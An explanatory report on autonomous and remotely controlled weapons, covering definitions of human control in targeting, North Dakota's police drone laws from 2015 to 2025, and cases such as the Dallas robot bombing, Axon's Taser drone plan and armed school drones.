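# Machines that decide on force: historical cases, and how writers have described the loss of human control

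## What it means for a machine to decide on force

A machine uses force autonomously when it selects a target and applies force to it without a person choosing that particular target. Some devices that do this are old and simple. A spring gun, a firearm with its trigger tied to a tripwire, shoots whoever walks into the wire. Many warships carry guns that can find and shoot down an incoming missile before a crew could take aim, and some newer drones can search an area for a target to hit. In public debate, people often group these weapons with machines that are much less autonomous, such as police robots that an officer steers and fires from a distance, or software that recommends whom to bomb or arrest.

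States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular kinds of arms. They still haven't agreed on a definition of these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a round of UN talks in November 2026 ended with a plan for more talks and no firm commitment.

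The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, objects to saying that weapons "decide". Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that a human always makes the decision to launch and stays answerable for it. It also says that the user of such a weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will set off the strike. Someone can therefore decide to use the weapon without anyone deciding on the particular target. So it helps to ask which part of the job the machine did, rather than whether it "decided".

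### The steps in a use of force

Soldiers call the run of actions that ends in an attack a "kill chain" or a "detect-to-engage" sequence, as CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, explains. Writers cut the chain in different places. Six steps cover most cases:

- Detect: a person or a sensor notices that something is there.
- Classify: the something gets a label, such as truck, missile or armed man.
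- Select: one particular thing with that label becomes the target.
- Authorise: a person with the power to do so permits force against that target.
- Fire: the gun goes off, or the drone dives.
- Abort: a person or a safety mechanism stops the attack before it lands.

Most arguments about autonomy are about selection, the choice of a target. Selection is easily confused with classification, but a radar that labels forty dots as aircraft has not selected any of them. Selecting a target and authorising an attack are also hard to tell apart when a pilot picks a target and shoots at it in the same second. They are clearly separate steps when software proposes the target and an officer approves or rejects it.

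### One drone in four configurations

Take a small drone with a camera and an explosive charge. Its user wants to destroy a rocket launcher.

In the first configuration, the piloted drone, an operator watches the video, spots the launcher and steers the drone into it. This is remote control, in which the machine does nothing important except carry out commands.

In the tracking drone, software takes control later in the sequence, after the operator has spotted the launcher and marked it on the screen. The software then keeps the drone pointed at the launcher all the way down. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (an explosive drone that circles until it or its operator finds a target), worked in nearly the same way. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that operators did most of the flying and gave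 up control only for the final dive, though the guidance system could pursue the chosen target after the data link failed.

With the supervised search drone, nobody chooses which particular launcher to attack. The operator draws a box on a map, loads a description of what a launcher looks like to the sensors, and sends the drone off. When the drone finds a match, it alerts the operator and attacks after a short delay unless the operator cancels.

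The unlinked search drone is the same aircraft with the same software but no working radio. The enemy may be jamming it, or the operator may have switched the radio off to avoid being located. The drone still searches and dives, but the operator learns the result later or never. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy could already find and destroy enemy radars by homing on their emissions, and Just Security describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

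| Step | Piloted drone | Tracking drone | Supervised search drone | Unlinked search drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Person | Person, sometimes with software | Machine | Machine |
| Classify | Person | Person, sometimes with software | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Person | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Authorise | Person | Person, on marking the target | Nobody for the particular target | Nobody for the particular target |
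| Fire | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Abort | Person | Person, while the link holds | Person, within the delay | Machine, if its programming allows |
| Human and the loop | In | In | On | Out |

The bottom row uses the common shorthand. A human is in the loop if the weapon cannot use force until that person approves each use, on the loop if the person can only veto, and out of the loop if the person has no part after activation. These terms are useful, but they don't specify how long the person has to decide or how much the person knows. A human is on the loop whether the veto window lasts two minutes or two seconds, and even if the operator sees only a grey smudge. Official phrases that sound similar may not mean the same thing. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service (2026) warns that this does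 not mean a human in the loop.

In the authorise row, a person did permit force before the search drones took off. That permission covered anything that matched the target profile inside the search area, for as long as the drone could fly. The ICRC concludes that, since no human can assess the strike after activation, the user must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful.

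A weapon can also change category when its radio link fails. A tracking drone that loses its link might carry on to the marked launcher, fly home, or start looking for something else, depending on how it was designed. The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomy required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not select new targets after losing communications. The 2023 version omits that sentence but has a broader rule that a weapon unable to complete an attack within the limits its commander and operator intended must either end the attack or get more input from the operator. A drone in that position without a radio link can only end the attack, because it cannot receive the input.

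### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which binds the American military but not other countries, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that "human" had been removed, but the directive's glossary still defines an operator as a person. The wording may change again, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. A week later, Gallego (2026), a U.S. senator, wrote to the defense secretary to ask what safeguards there would be if a revision curtailed the judgement of commanders and operators.

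The ICRC's definition is close to the American one, but it also describes how the weapon works. After a person activates the weapon, sensor readings trigger the use of force. The sensors may measure heat, movement, shape, weight, sound or radio signals. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, the set of readings it treats as marking a target. A profile might be the infrared signature of a type of armoured vehicle, or its speed and direction. The weapon may use artificial intelligence but does not have to.

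Neither the Pentagon nor the ICRC would call the piloted drone or the tracking drone autonomous. The Pentagon classes the tracking drone as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target, and the ICRC does not count "locking on" to a pre-defined target as selection. Both search drones are autonomous weapons under both definitions. The Pentagon calls the one whose operator has a veto an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", which is a kind of autonomous weapon.

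The hard cases fall between tracking a target and searching for one. Under the American directive, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group" instead of a single object. The group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether drones that then hunt for individual tanks nearby are still attacking the group that a person selected. They seem not to be, because they would have to identify without human help which tanks had belonged to the formation.

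A weapon needs little technology to meet the definitions. After someone lays a mine and leaves, pressure or a pulled wire sets it off. Its target profile may be just a certain weight on a plate. The ICRC classes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. Mines also seem to fit the Pentagon's definition, but the directive excludes them by name.

Whether a homing torpedo selects its own target depends on what its crew picked out before firing. Navies have had torpedoes that steer towards the sound of a ship since the Second World War. If a submarine crew chooses a destroyer and fires when no other vessel is near, the crew has selected the target. The Pentagon treats homing munitions as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximise the chance that only the chosen target is in range of the seeker when it switches on. If the crew instead sends the same torpedo into a strait to find any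 ship with the right sound, the torpedo selects the target. The Congressional Research Service notes that the American categories depend mainly on the operator's role and not on how sophisticated the weapon is.

Both definitions cover weapons, which leaves out a growing class of software. A decision-support system recommends a target, an arrest or a detention, and a person then approves it. The ICRC puts such tools outside its definition, but *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This view has some merit, since a program that has detected, classified and proposed a target has done most of the targeting work. But calling every such program an autonomous weapon would hide that a person had the power to refuse. Evidence can sometimes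 settle the separate question of whether the person used that power.

### Three ways to lose control

People speak of "losing control" of a weapon in situations that have little in common.

Suppose the operator of the supervised search drone presses cancel, but a software fault makes the drone dive anyway. This is a malfunction because the machine did not do what its makers built it to do. Engineers can look for the fault.

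A drone can destroy the wrong target even when every component works. Suppose the target profile describes a long, warm vehicle with a row of tubes on its back, and a farm lorry carrying irrigation pipes drives into the search area. The drone finds a match and destroys the lorry. Testing each component would reveal no fault, because the error was in the profile or in the choice to use it near farms. The ICRC warns of strikes triggered by a person or object that was not the intended target, and expects the risk to grow in more complex surroundings.

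In the last situation, a person approves the attack without judging it. The drone shows the lorry on a screen and waits for approval. The operator has approved forty such images that day, has five seconds for this one, and presses yes, so there was formally a human in the loop. One cause may be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence, but haste, orders or a poor picture could produce the same result. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that weapons may have to run at human speed, and that the user must understand both the weapon and the place where it operates. On this view, careful human work at earlier stages cannot substitute for control at the time of use.

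Official vocabulary blurs these differences. The Pentagon's term "failure" covers malfunctions and coding errors, but also human error, enemy decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A statement that a weapon failed therefore doesn't specify whether it broke or worked exactly as designed. "Unintended engagement" means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, whatever the cause. A hurried approval may not count as one, because formally the operator did intend to hit the object on the screen.

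### Killing, stopping and holding

Most writing on autonomous weapons is about killing in war, but the same six steps describe a police drone with a Taser. Tasers, tear gas and other less-lethal weapons are meant to stop people without killing them, though they sometimes do kill. North Dakota's law on police drones uses the term "less than lethal". The American directive applies to both lethal and non-lethal force, but only within the military, and the ICRC's paper doesn't cover law enforcement, so a police department that wanted to arm a drone would have to look elsewhere for its rules.

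Restraint differs because the machine may apply no force itself. When software matches a face to a wanted person and officers arrest the man it named, the software has detected, classified and proposed a selection, and people have done the rest. The abort step also lasts much longer. Nobody can recall a bullet, but police can release the wrong man an hour or a month after arresting him, although he has still lost the time he spent in custody.

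### Evidence about who decided

The machine alone rarely shows which configuration was in use. Anduril has marketed the Altius, an American drone, with an operator "on the loop", who can intervene in a mission that the drone could complete by itself. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator has to make the final call on each target. The wreckage of an Altius would therefore show that it could have selected a target, but not whether it had. Other kinds of records give more direct evidence of what the people involved did, but each is incomplete.

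| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer about who decided | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative records | Which steps did lawmakers mean to allow a machine to perform? | Whether anyone ever used the permission |
| Court files | Who signed or acted, and what did they say they relied on? | How the software reached its result |
| Accident inquiries | Which step went wrong, and what did the crew see at the time? | How often the same crew and machine got it right |
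| Insider accounts | How did people treat the machine's output in daily work? | Whether the teller saw enough, and is accurate |
| Wreckage and field reports | Which steps could the machine perform? | Which mode was on, and whether a person chose the target |
| Experiments and surveys | How do people tend to judge when a machine advises them? | What happened in any particular attack or arrest |

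## North Dakota's armed police drone law, 2015 to 2025

In August 2015 a law on police drones took effect in North Dakota, and news sites around the world reported that the state had legalised armed drones. Most of the law, House Bill 1328, is about search warrants, but one sentence forbids police from arming drones with lethal weapons. The ban doesn't cover Tasers, tear gas or other less-lethal weapons, so police could still mount them.

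The law did not give any machine the power to decide on force. It covers any aircraft without a person on board, including one that an officer steers by hand for the whole flight, and it does not distinguish between remote control and autonomous use of force. The legislature did not take up that distinction until 2025, in House Bill 1613.

### How a ban on all weapons became a ban on lethal ones

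Rick Becker, a Republican state representative from Bismarck, sponsored the 2015 bill after a similar one failed in 2013. In KAXE's *North Dakota Law Aims To Set Parameters For Police Use Of Drones* (2015), a public radio interview, he said the main aim was to make police get a warrant before watching private citizens from the air. He also hoped other states would copy the bill, so it included a ban on arming police drones in any way.

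A marked-up copy of the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1328* shows that the original ban covered nonlethal weapons as well as lethal ones. It gave examples of both, from firearms to pepper spray and devices that use sound as a weapon.

Police groups opposed the whole bill at its first hearing, on 4 February 2015, and state officials worried that it would deter drone companies. The House Judiciary Committee then asked the police to redraft it. Bruce Burkett, who spoke for the North Dakota Peace Officers Association, later told senators that the result was "85% of our language". The North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2015 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2015) list the changes. One narrows the ban by removing the words "or nonlethal", another deletes the examples, and a third replaces "state agency" with "law enforcement agency", which more plainly includes city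 police and county sheriffs.

The committee adopted these changes under a deadline on 18 February, and one member complained of seeing them for the first time that day. The meeting's minutes record no discussion of weapons. Even the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which wanted a stricter bill, asked the Senate only to restore a clause on surveillance. But Becker objected to the change, telling senators that there should be "a nice red line" against arming drones because an officer who fires from far away is separated from the action.

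The House passed the bill 74 to 19 and the Senate passed it 29 to 17, according to *ND HB1328* (2015) from LegiScan, a service that tracks legislation. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2015) dates the governor's signature to 15 April.

Michael Reitan, the association's president and the police chief of West Fargo, explained why police wanted the narrower ban. He said SWAT officers wanted to be able to deliver nonlethal munitions to a barricaded suspect, and perhaps to release pepper spray from a drone. The record doesn't show that anyone had a drone ready to arm.

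### The headlines of August 2015

Techdirt's *Bill That Was Supposed To Limit Police Drone Activity Changed By Lobbyist* (2015) said the amendment had made the bill "about legalizing weaponized drones for police". Another headline, preserved in the legislature's files, read "First State Legalizes Taser Drones for Cops, Thanks to a Lobbyist". Some writers on AI risk still cite the law in these terms. A police trade magazine was more careful in *N.D. Allows Less-Lethal Weapons on L.E. UAVs* (2015), although "allows" can also suggest a permission that the law's text doesn't contain.

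The reporters were right about the lobbyist but wrong to write "legalizes", since North Dakota had no earlier law against Tasers on drones. *House Votes to Allow Non-Lethal Weapons on Drones After Heated Debate*, from the local political site Say Anything Blog, incorrectly calls such weapons "explicitly legal" and, one sentence later, correctly calls them "legal by omission".

In an article reprinted in the North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2017 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2017), the *Grand Forks Herald* reviewed state legislation from 2013 to 2015 and found seven states that banned some form of armed drone. North Dakota banned only lethal weapons on drones. Maine, Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Virginia and Wisconsin banned both lethal and less-lethal ones. In the other 43 states, police could put a Taser on a drone, as they could in North Dakota.

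By the same count, those 43 states had no outright ban on a drone with a gun either. Although this conclusion is not in the article, the supposedly permissive new law therefore left North Dakota's police with less freedom to arm drones than police had in most of the country.

But some of the other bans were much tougher. According to a National Conference of State Legislatures summary that the 2015 committee had on file, North Carolina and Wisconsin had made it a felony to possess an armed drone. The *Herald*'s count is also more than ten years old, so it does not show how many states ban armed police drones in 2026.

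### Whether any agency armed a drone

When the law took effect, the Grand Forks County Sheriff's Department was the only police agency in the state with clearance to fly drones. Its drone unit had flown 16 missions since 2012. None of its approved missions, which included photographing crime scenes and searching for missing people, called for a weapon. Sheriff Bob Rost told the *Herald* that state law was "so wide open that you can, but we're not going to". The city's police chief said he would be "hard pressed to find a legitimate need to weaponize".

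Other documents support Rost's denial. Popular Science's *No, North Dakota Isn't Outfitting Police Drones With Tasers* quotes the unit's written policy, which prohibits projectile, chemical and electrical weapons. MuckRock's *Grand Forks County, ND Sheriff Drone Documents* (2013) shows that more than two years before the headlines, the sheriff's office wrote in response to a public records request that the aircraft "cannot carry any weapons".

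Becker replied that departments change their policies. His point is fair, since a sheriff can rewrite a policy without asking the legislature, and other agencies soon bought their own drones.

Later hearings produced no sign of an armed police drone in the state. In 2017 a legislator asked Burkett whether drones delivered tear gas anywhere, and he knew of no case. In 2025 officers from several agencies said they had used drones to photograph accidents, look for missing people, search houses before officers went in, and inspect a derailed train that was too dangerous to approach. None mentioned a weapon on a drone. The testimony can't rule one out, because the 2015 law required police to document surveillance flights but not to report armed ones.

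### The failed bans of 2017 and 2019

Becker tried twice more to ban less-lethal weapons on police drones. The House Judiciary Committee recommended against House Bill 1167 by 9 votes to 4, and the House defeated it 36 to 56 on 21 February 2017, according to Plural Policy's *HB 1167* (2017). DSIAC, a US defence information centre, reported after the vote that officials still did not intend to arm drones. In 2019 the committee recommended against House Bill 1231 by 8 votes to 6, and the 2015 wording stayed in force.

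Police opposed the 2017 bill less strongly than the floor vote suggests. Burkett told the committee that he was against weaponising drones, and wrote that the weapons clause would have "very little impact on our actual use of drones". He objected instead to a clause that would have let people sue over misuse. Lawrence Klemin, a committee member, called the bill "largely a press reaction".

By 2019 the sheriffs had organised, and their representative, Donnell Preskey, defended the weapons. The North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2019 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2019) show that Preskey presented less-lethal force from a drone as a way to keep both citizens and officers safe. If an armed man is shut inside a house, for example, a drone could carry tear gas to a window so that no officer has to walk up to it. Representative Aaron McWilliams wanted police to have the same tools for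 crowds, and thought tear gas or a smoke grenade from a drone could be a good deterrent.

Becker mainly argued that officers would judge less well from a distance, with a screen and a button, than when standing in front of a crowd, where they can see how people are behaving and have to face them. Another legislator said that a friend who had directed military drones in Iraq had struck a wedding party, believing a target was there.

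The ACLU added in 2017 that weapons become less accurate with distance. It also warned that crowd-control weapons can set off a panic, and noted that 39 people had died in 2015 in connection with police use of Tasers. Neither side offered tests of the accuracy claim. When Becker asked in 2019 about the range of such weapons, Preskey did not know.

Legislators had protests in mind, because police had recently spent months facing demonstrators against the Dakota Access oil pipeline south of Bismarck. Becker argued that the possibility of tear gas or bean bag rounds from overhead threatened free speech. Representative Ruth Buffalo asked members to distinguish an armed stand-off from a peaceful protest. Her remark seems the most useful in either debate, because the best argument for the weapons was their use in stand-offs and the best argument against them was their use on crowds. A bill could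 have allowed the first use and banned the second, but neither bill did.

Kim Koppelman, who chaired the committee, objected that Becker's bill targeted a technology rather than an action. He argued that if an officer misbehaves, it shouldn't matter whether the officer used a fist or a drone. That argument holds for an officer who means to do harm, but it doesn't address the worry that distance makes well-meaning officers more likely to hurt the wrong person.

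The 2019 committee also could not settle what counted as a weapon. One amendment would have deleted the word "lethal", leaving a ban on "any weapons". But the chapter didn't define a weapon, and the state's definition of a "dangerous weapon" leaves out sprays containing CS gas, a common tear gas. One supporter of the amendment believed it would still have let police drop tear gas, but Becker believed it would not. The amendment failed on a voice vote.

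### The objections that reshaped House Bill 1613

The 2025 bill was much stricter when its sponsor, Jared Hendrix, first proposed it. That version would have barred officers from using a drone or robot to serve an arrest warrant, take a person into custody, negotiate with a hostage-taker or manage traffic. It would also have required a warrant before using one to gather evidence or watch a public event.

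The North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025) include an objection from Sergeant Dustin Miller of the Bismarck police, who wrote that a warrant often takes two or three hours, too long when a suspect is running away. Others pointed out that a negotiator who talks through a robot doesn't have to stand within range of a gun. Hendrix offered a second draft, which allowed deadly force from a drone or robot only as a last resort and required a report to the attorney general within 24 hours. The committee set that aside too and replaced the whole text with a plan to extend the drone law to robots and ban lethal weapons on both.

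The House version defined a robot as an object or system that "senses, processes, and acts using technology". Jesse Jahner, the sheriff of Cass County, told the Senate that body cameras and patrol-car computers would fit that description. His more serious complaint concerned the region's bomb squad, which uses a robot with a "disruptor cannon", a device for disabling explosives that he described as a lethal weapon. If the bill banned the robot, bomb technicians might have to handle explosives themselves.

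Terry Effertz of TechND, a technology industry group, supplied a narrower definition that covered only machines with some autonomy. On 9 April, Senator Jose Castaneda proposed an amendment that used it almost word for word. The amendment excluded police cameras by name and made an exception for dangerous objects such as bombs. According to the minutes, groups that had opposed the bill accepted the changes. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1613* (2025) records the final votes as 91 to 0 in the House and 46 to 0 in the Senate.

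### What the 2025 text requires

Three definitions do most of the work.

- "Autonomously" means that a thing operates or governs itself "without direct human control".
- "Remotely" means "directly controlled by human action and decisions".
- A "robot" is a powered machine or system that, once switched on, operates at least partly autonomously, performing physical tasks or making decisions "without real-time human control".

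The rule for less-lethal weapons applies to both drones and robots. An agency may not authorise one to deploy such a weapon "unless the weapon is controlled remotely and cannot be activated autonomously". These conditions cover only the weapon, so a drone may fly and follow a person autonomously as long as an officer controls the Taser.

The word "cannot" in the second condition restricts what the machine is able to do, whereas most rules about human control restrict how people use it. A drone whose Taser has an automatic firing mode breaks the rule even if the officer never switches that mode on. An inspector could check for such a mode without knowing what the officer did, which would avoid the problem with drones like the Altius, whose hardware doesn't show whether a person made the final decision. It is unclear from the text whether a software lock is enough, since a later update could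 remove it.

The 2015 ban on lethal weapons aboard drones remains, with no exceptions. A ground robot may deploy a lethal weapon, but only if the weapon meets the same two conditions and only for two purposes. The first is to neutralise an object that might explode or that immediately threatens public safety or property. The second is to prevent an imminent and substantial risk of death or serious injury, where an officer on the spot could lawfully have used lethal force. This second purpose seems to cover what Dallas police did in 2016, when they used a robot carrying an explosive to kill a gunman.

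Before an agency authorises any force by drones or robots, it must adopt a policy on such force that identifies who may authorise it. An agency that deploys a robot with a lethal weapon must also document that it met these requirements.

The headlines of 2015 fit the 2025 text better than they fit the 2015 law. The 2015 law did not mention less-lethal weapons, while the 2025 text sets conditions for police to use them. These conditions are the state's first limit on such weapons and its first acknowledgement in law that a police drone might carry one.

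The text creates no penalty for breaking the weapons rules and no new right to sue, and it doesn't require the report to the attorney general that Hendrix had proposed. It also omits the early clause against using a machine to take someone into custody. Using a robot to block a doorway and keep a suspect inside isn't deploying a weapon, so only the agency's own force policy would govern it.

The definitions also leave a gap between the two classes of weapon. A lethal weapon is one designed to cause death or serious injury. A "less than lethal weapon" creates no substantial risk of either when a trained person uses it. A bean bag gun that often causes serious injury, but was not designed to, might fit neither definition. Read literally, the weapons rules would then not apply to it, which is very unlikely to be what the legislature wanted.

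### The four drones under North Dakota law

The four drones from the previous section could also be used in a police operation, with a Taser in place of the explosive and a wanted man as the target instead of a rocket launcher.

| Drone with a Taser | Who fires | 2015 law | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone | Officer | No ban | Lawful, if the Taser has no automatic firing mode and the agency has a force policy |
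| Tracking drone | Software, after an officer marks the man | No ban | Unlawful |
| Supervised search drone | Software, unless an officer cancels | No ban | Unlawful |
| Unlinked search drone | Software | No ban | Unlawful |

For ten years, North Dakota's drone law would not have stopped a police department from sending out a Taser drone that chose its own targets, although constitutional limits on police force would still have applied. Nobody seems to have considered this in 2015, when the debate was about which weapons a drone might carry and everyone assumed an officer would fire them.

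Under the 2025 text, a human on the loop isn't enough, because the weapon still activates by itself if the officer does nothing. The rule also keeps the Taser from firing if the radio link is lost, because the officer can no longer control it and it can't activate itself. A gun or explosive on any of the four drones would be unlawful under both laws.

### Whether software may aim

The tracking drone in the table fires by itself. A police department could change it so that software keeps the Taser pointed at a running man and an officer presses the button to fire. The law has no wording on aiming, selecting or targeting, so whether it allows this version depends on what it means to control a weapon "directly".

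An agency could argue that firing the Taser is what counts. The officer saw the man, decided to shock him and pressed the button, and the software only steadied the weapon. The agency could compare the software to a camera's image stabilization, which doesn't change who took the photograph.

On the other side, "remotely" requires human action and decisions, and controlling a weapon includes controlling where it points. The structure of the rule supports this view. If only firing mattered, requiring that the weapon cannot activate autonomously would have been enough. The legislature added a separate requirement of remote control, and courts usually avoid readings that make a phrase redundant.

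Whether the weapon is lawful probably depends on who chose the target. If an officer marked one person on the screen and the software only kept the Taser aimed at that person, a human made the most important decision, and the arrangement is likely to be lawful. If the software scanned a crowd, chose someone and aimed the Taser, leaving the officer to press the button, it would be hard to describe the weapon as directly controlled by human decisions. But the text doesn't explicitly forbid this, and a police department that wanted the feature could argue that it is lawful.

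### Whether a remote-controlled robot is a "robot"

The other doubt is whether the limits on lethal and less-lethal weapons cover every ground robot. The 2025 law defines a "robot" as a machine that operates at least partly autonomously. Read literally, this excludes a tracked machine that an officer drives by joystick and that has no automatic functions, so the limits would not apply to it. Drones don't have the same gap, because the definition of an unmanned aerial vehicle doesn't mention autonomy.

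The history of the bill supports the literal reading. When Effertz proposed the definition, TechND's list of tools that the House version would wrongly regulate began with remote-controlled bomb disposal units. Hendrix had offered senators alternative wording that expressly included "remote operated" robots, but they did not adopt it.

However, one exception suggests that an ordinary bomb robot does count as a "robot" under the law. After Jahner complained about the bomb squad's cannon, the legislature allowed a robot to use a lethal weapon on a dangerous object. It would hardly have needed to do so if the law didn't cover bomb robots. Some senators may have thought they were regulating such machines and then exempting them.

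The literal reading still looks stronger, since it follows the words and the reason Effertz gave for them. The choice of reading may not matter for many machines, because a robot that can right itself after a fall, or back up when it loses its signal, arguably operates "in part autonomously" and is therefore covered. But the result is odd for the simplest machines, since a police department would face none of the limits in this chapter if it put a gun on a robot with no autonomy, but would have to satisfy all of them if the robot could climb stairs by itself.

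## Police and border machines that have carried weapons

The first robot that American police used to kill someone could not make any decisions. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas, Micah Johnson, shot and killed five police officers and wounded several more. The Texas Tribune reported that hours of negotiation ended in an exchange of gunfire. Police then attached about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it to Johnson and set off the charge, killing him.

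The police chief, David Brown, gave the order. His officers had improvised the plan in 15 or 20 minutes, according to True Crime News' *How police used robot, explosives to take out Dallas sniper*. The robot was a Remotec Andros, which an operator steers by cable or radio using a camera, as Atherton explained in *Did The Dallas Bomb Robot Set A Precedent For Police?*. Officers therefore chose the target, moved the explosive into place and detonated it. Using the robot meant that nobody had to walk up to an armed man.

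Most armed machines that police and border forces have used since then work in much the same way. A few have software that helps with aiming, and sources disagree about whether one South Korean sentry gun can fire by itself.

### San Francisco's vote and reversal

California police need advance permission for a plan like the one in Dallas. A state law, Assembly Bill 481, requires an agency to get its local governing body to approve a policy on such equipment, even for machines it already owns. San Francisco's police acquired their robots between 2010 and 2017, mainly to deal with bombs and hazardous materials. The policy they proposed in 2022 was their first to address using force with a robot.

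San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved the police department's policy on remote-controlled robots by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November 2022. The department described the conditions in *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots 22-172* (2022). In extreme circumstances, a robot could carry an explosive charge to break into a building and disorient or incapacitate a violent or armed person inside. The department acknowledged that the charge could kill. Officers would control the robot remotely, and only the chief and two other senior officers could authorise this use. The department had no plans to give any robot a gun.

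Protesters gathered outside City Hall, and on 6 December the supervisors reversed their decision. They temporarily banned police from using robots for deadly force and sent the issue back to a committee. The vote was unanimous according to Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022), but 8 to 3 according to San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD's killer robots are off the table for now* (2022). The press wrote of "killer robots" throughout, although both votes were about whether officers could use robots to kill from a distance.

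### Axon's plan for Taser drones

On 2 June 2022, Axon, the American company that makes the Taser, announced a plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places. The announcement came soon after mass shootings at a supermarket in Buffalo and a school in Uvalde, Texas.

In Axon's design, people and AI would monitor cameras to detect a threat. A remote operator would then decide whether to fire, and would accept legal and moral responsibility for doing so. Government Fleet's *Axon Developing TASER Drone for Active Shooter Response* (2022) reports that Axon was also developing "targeting algorithms" to help the operator aim. North Dakota's 2025 law does not make clear whether such help is compatible with direct human control.

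Axon's AI Ethics Board, a group of outside advisers, had spent more than a year considering an earlier version of the drone, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Police would have used that version only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board still voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial. Nine of the 13 members resigned after the June announcement.

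The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) explains why they resigned. They objected to constant camera surveillance, which they expected to harm communities that police already watch too closely. They also thought the drone had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings, and they complained that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them. They warned that AI-powered surveillance would activate the drones, but they did not accuse the company of letting a machine choose whom to shock.

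Axon responded by pausing development, as Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reported. But it did not give up the idea, and the next year its chief executive, Rick Smith, announced partnerships with several drone companies, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*. No police force seems to have put a drone with automatic aiming into service.

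### The school drones of 2026

Another company has since put armed drones in schools. Press reports call it both Campus Guardian Angel and Mithril Defense, and its pilots work from a control room in Austin, Texas. When a teacher presses a panic button, the pilots launch drones from boxes in the school and fly them through the corridors, using the drones' cameras and maps of the building. They can distract an attacker with strobe lights and sirens, spray pepper gel, or ram the person at up to 60 miles an hour. The company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds, Roebuck (2026) reports in *Could drones stop a school shooter?*

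*Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that at least nine schools were due to have the system in the 2026–27 school year, with three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. Deltona High School in Florida was the first and has about 40 drones covering parts of its campus. Florida paid $557,000 for its trial and has approved another $564,000 to continue. The new money will bring in three more school districts, according to WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*.

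The company has demonstrated its drones in Texas more often than it has sold them there. By March 2026 it had shown them 25 times around the country, about half of those times at Texas schools, according to The Texas Tribune's *Photos*. The Boerne school district was testing the system but had no contract for it. Parents in the Spring Branch district had set out to raise $500,000 for a trial at two campuses, but the district had not committed to one. The newspaper had first reported that Spring Branch planned to install the drones and that Boerne was looking for money to do so, and it later corrected both statements.

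Nobody has yet used the drones in a real shooting. Florida plans to evaluate its trial by counting violent incidents, measuring response times, and asking students, parents and staff whether they feel safer. These measures are unlikely to show whether the drones can stop an attacker. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) cites a count of 13 school shootings that hurt or killed someone in the United States from January to late May 2026. The country has roughly 100,000 public schools, so the chance that any of the nine schools will have a shooting in a given year is probably about 1 per cent or less.

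Critics have practical doubts about the drones. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that gunmen move very quickly and that several teachers often press their alert buttons at once, which makes it hard to locate the attacker. The drones can break some windows but can't get through a closed door. EFF, an American digital rights group, points out that an attacker might shoot at a drone and hit people fleeing behind it.

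Human pilots choose the targets here, but they have to choose quickly. Curtis Lavarello, who leads another school safety consultancy, told Reynolds that a pilot might mistake a fleeing student or a police officer for the attacker. Speaking to the teachers who raised the alarm may help, but the pilots will have little time for that if the goal is to reach the attacker in 15 seconds.

### Tear gas from the air

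Israel's Border Police used drones to drop tear gas on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza fence in March 2018. A reporter saw one drone release about ten canisters from a height of 10 to 20 metres, and the falling canisters injured several people, according to Ynetnews' *New drone technology drops tear gas on Gaza protesters*. Nothing in the accounts of these drones indicates that they chose when to drop the gas. The system has a camera and can release its canisters one at a time or all together, which suggests that an operator was watching a screen. A police spokesman described the drone as "letting go of tear gas" in areas that police wanted to keep protesters out of, which could imply that the drone itself made the decision.

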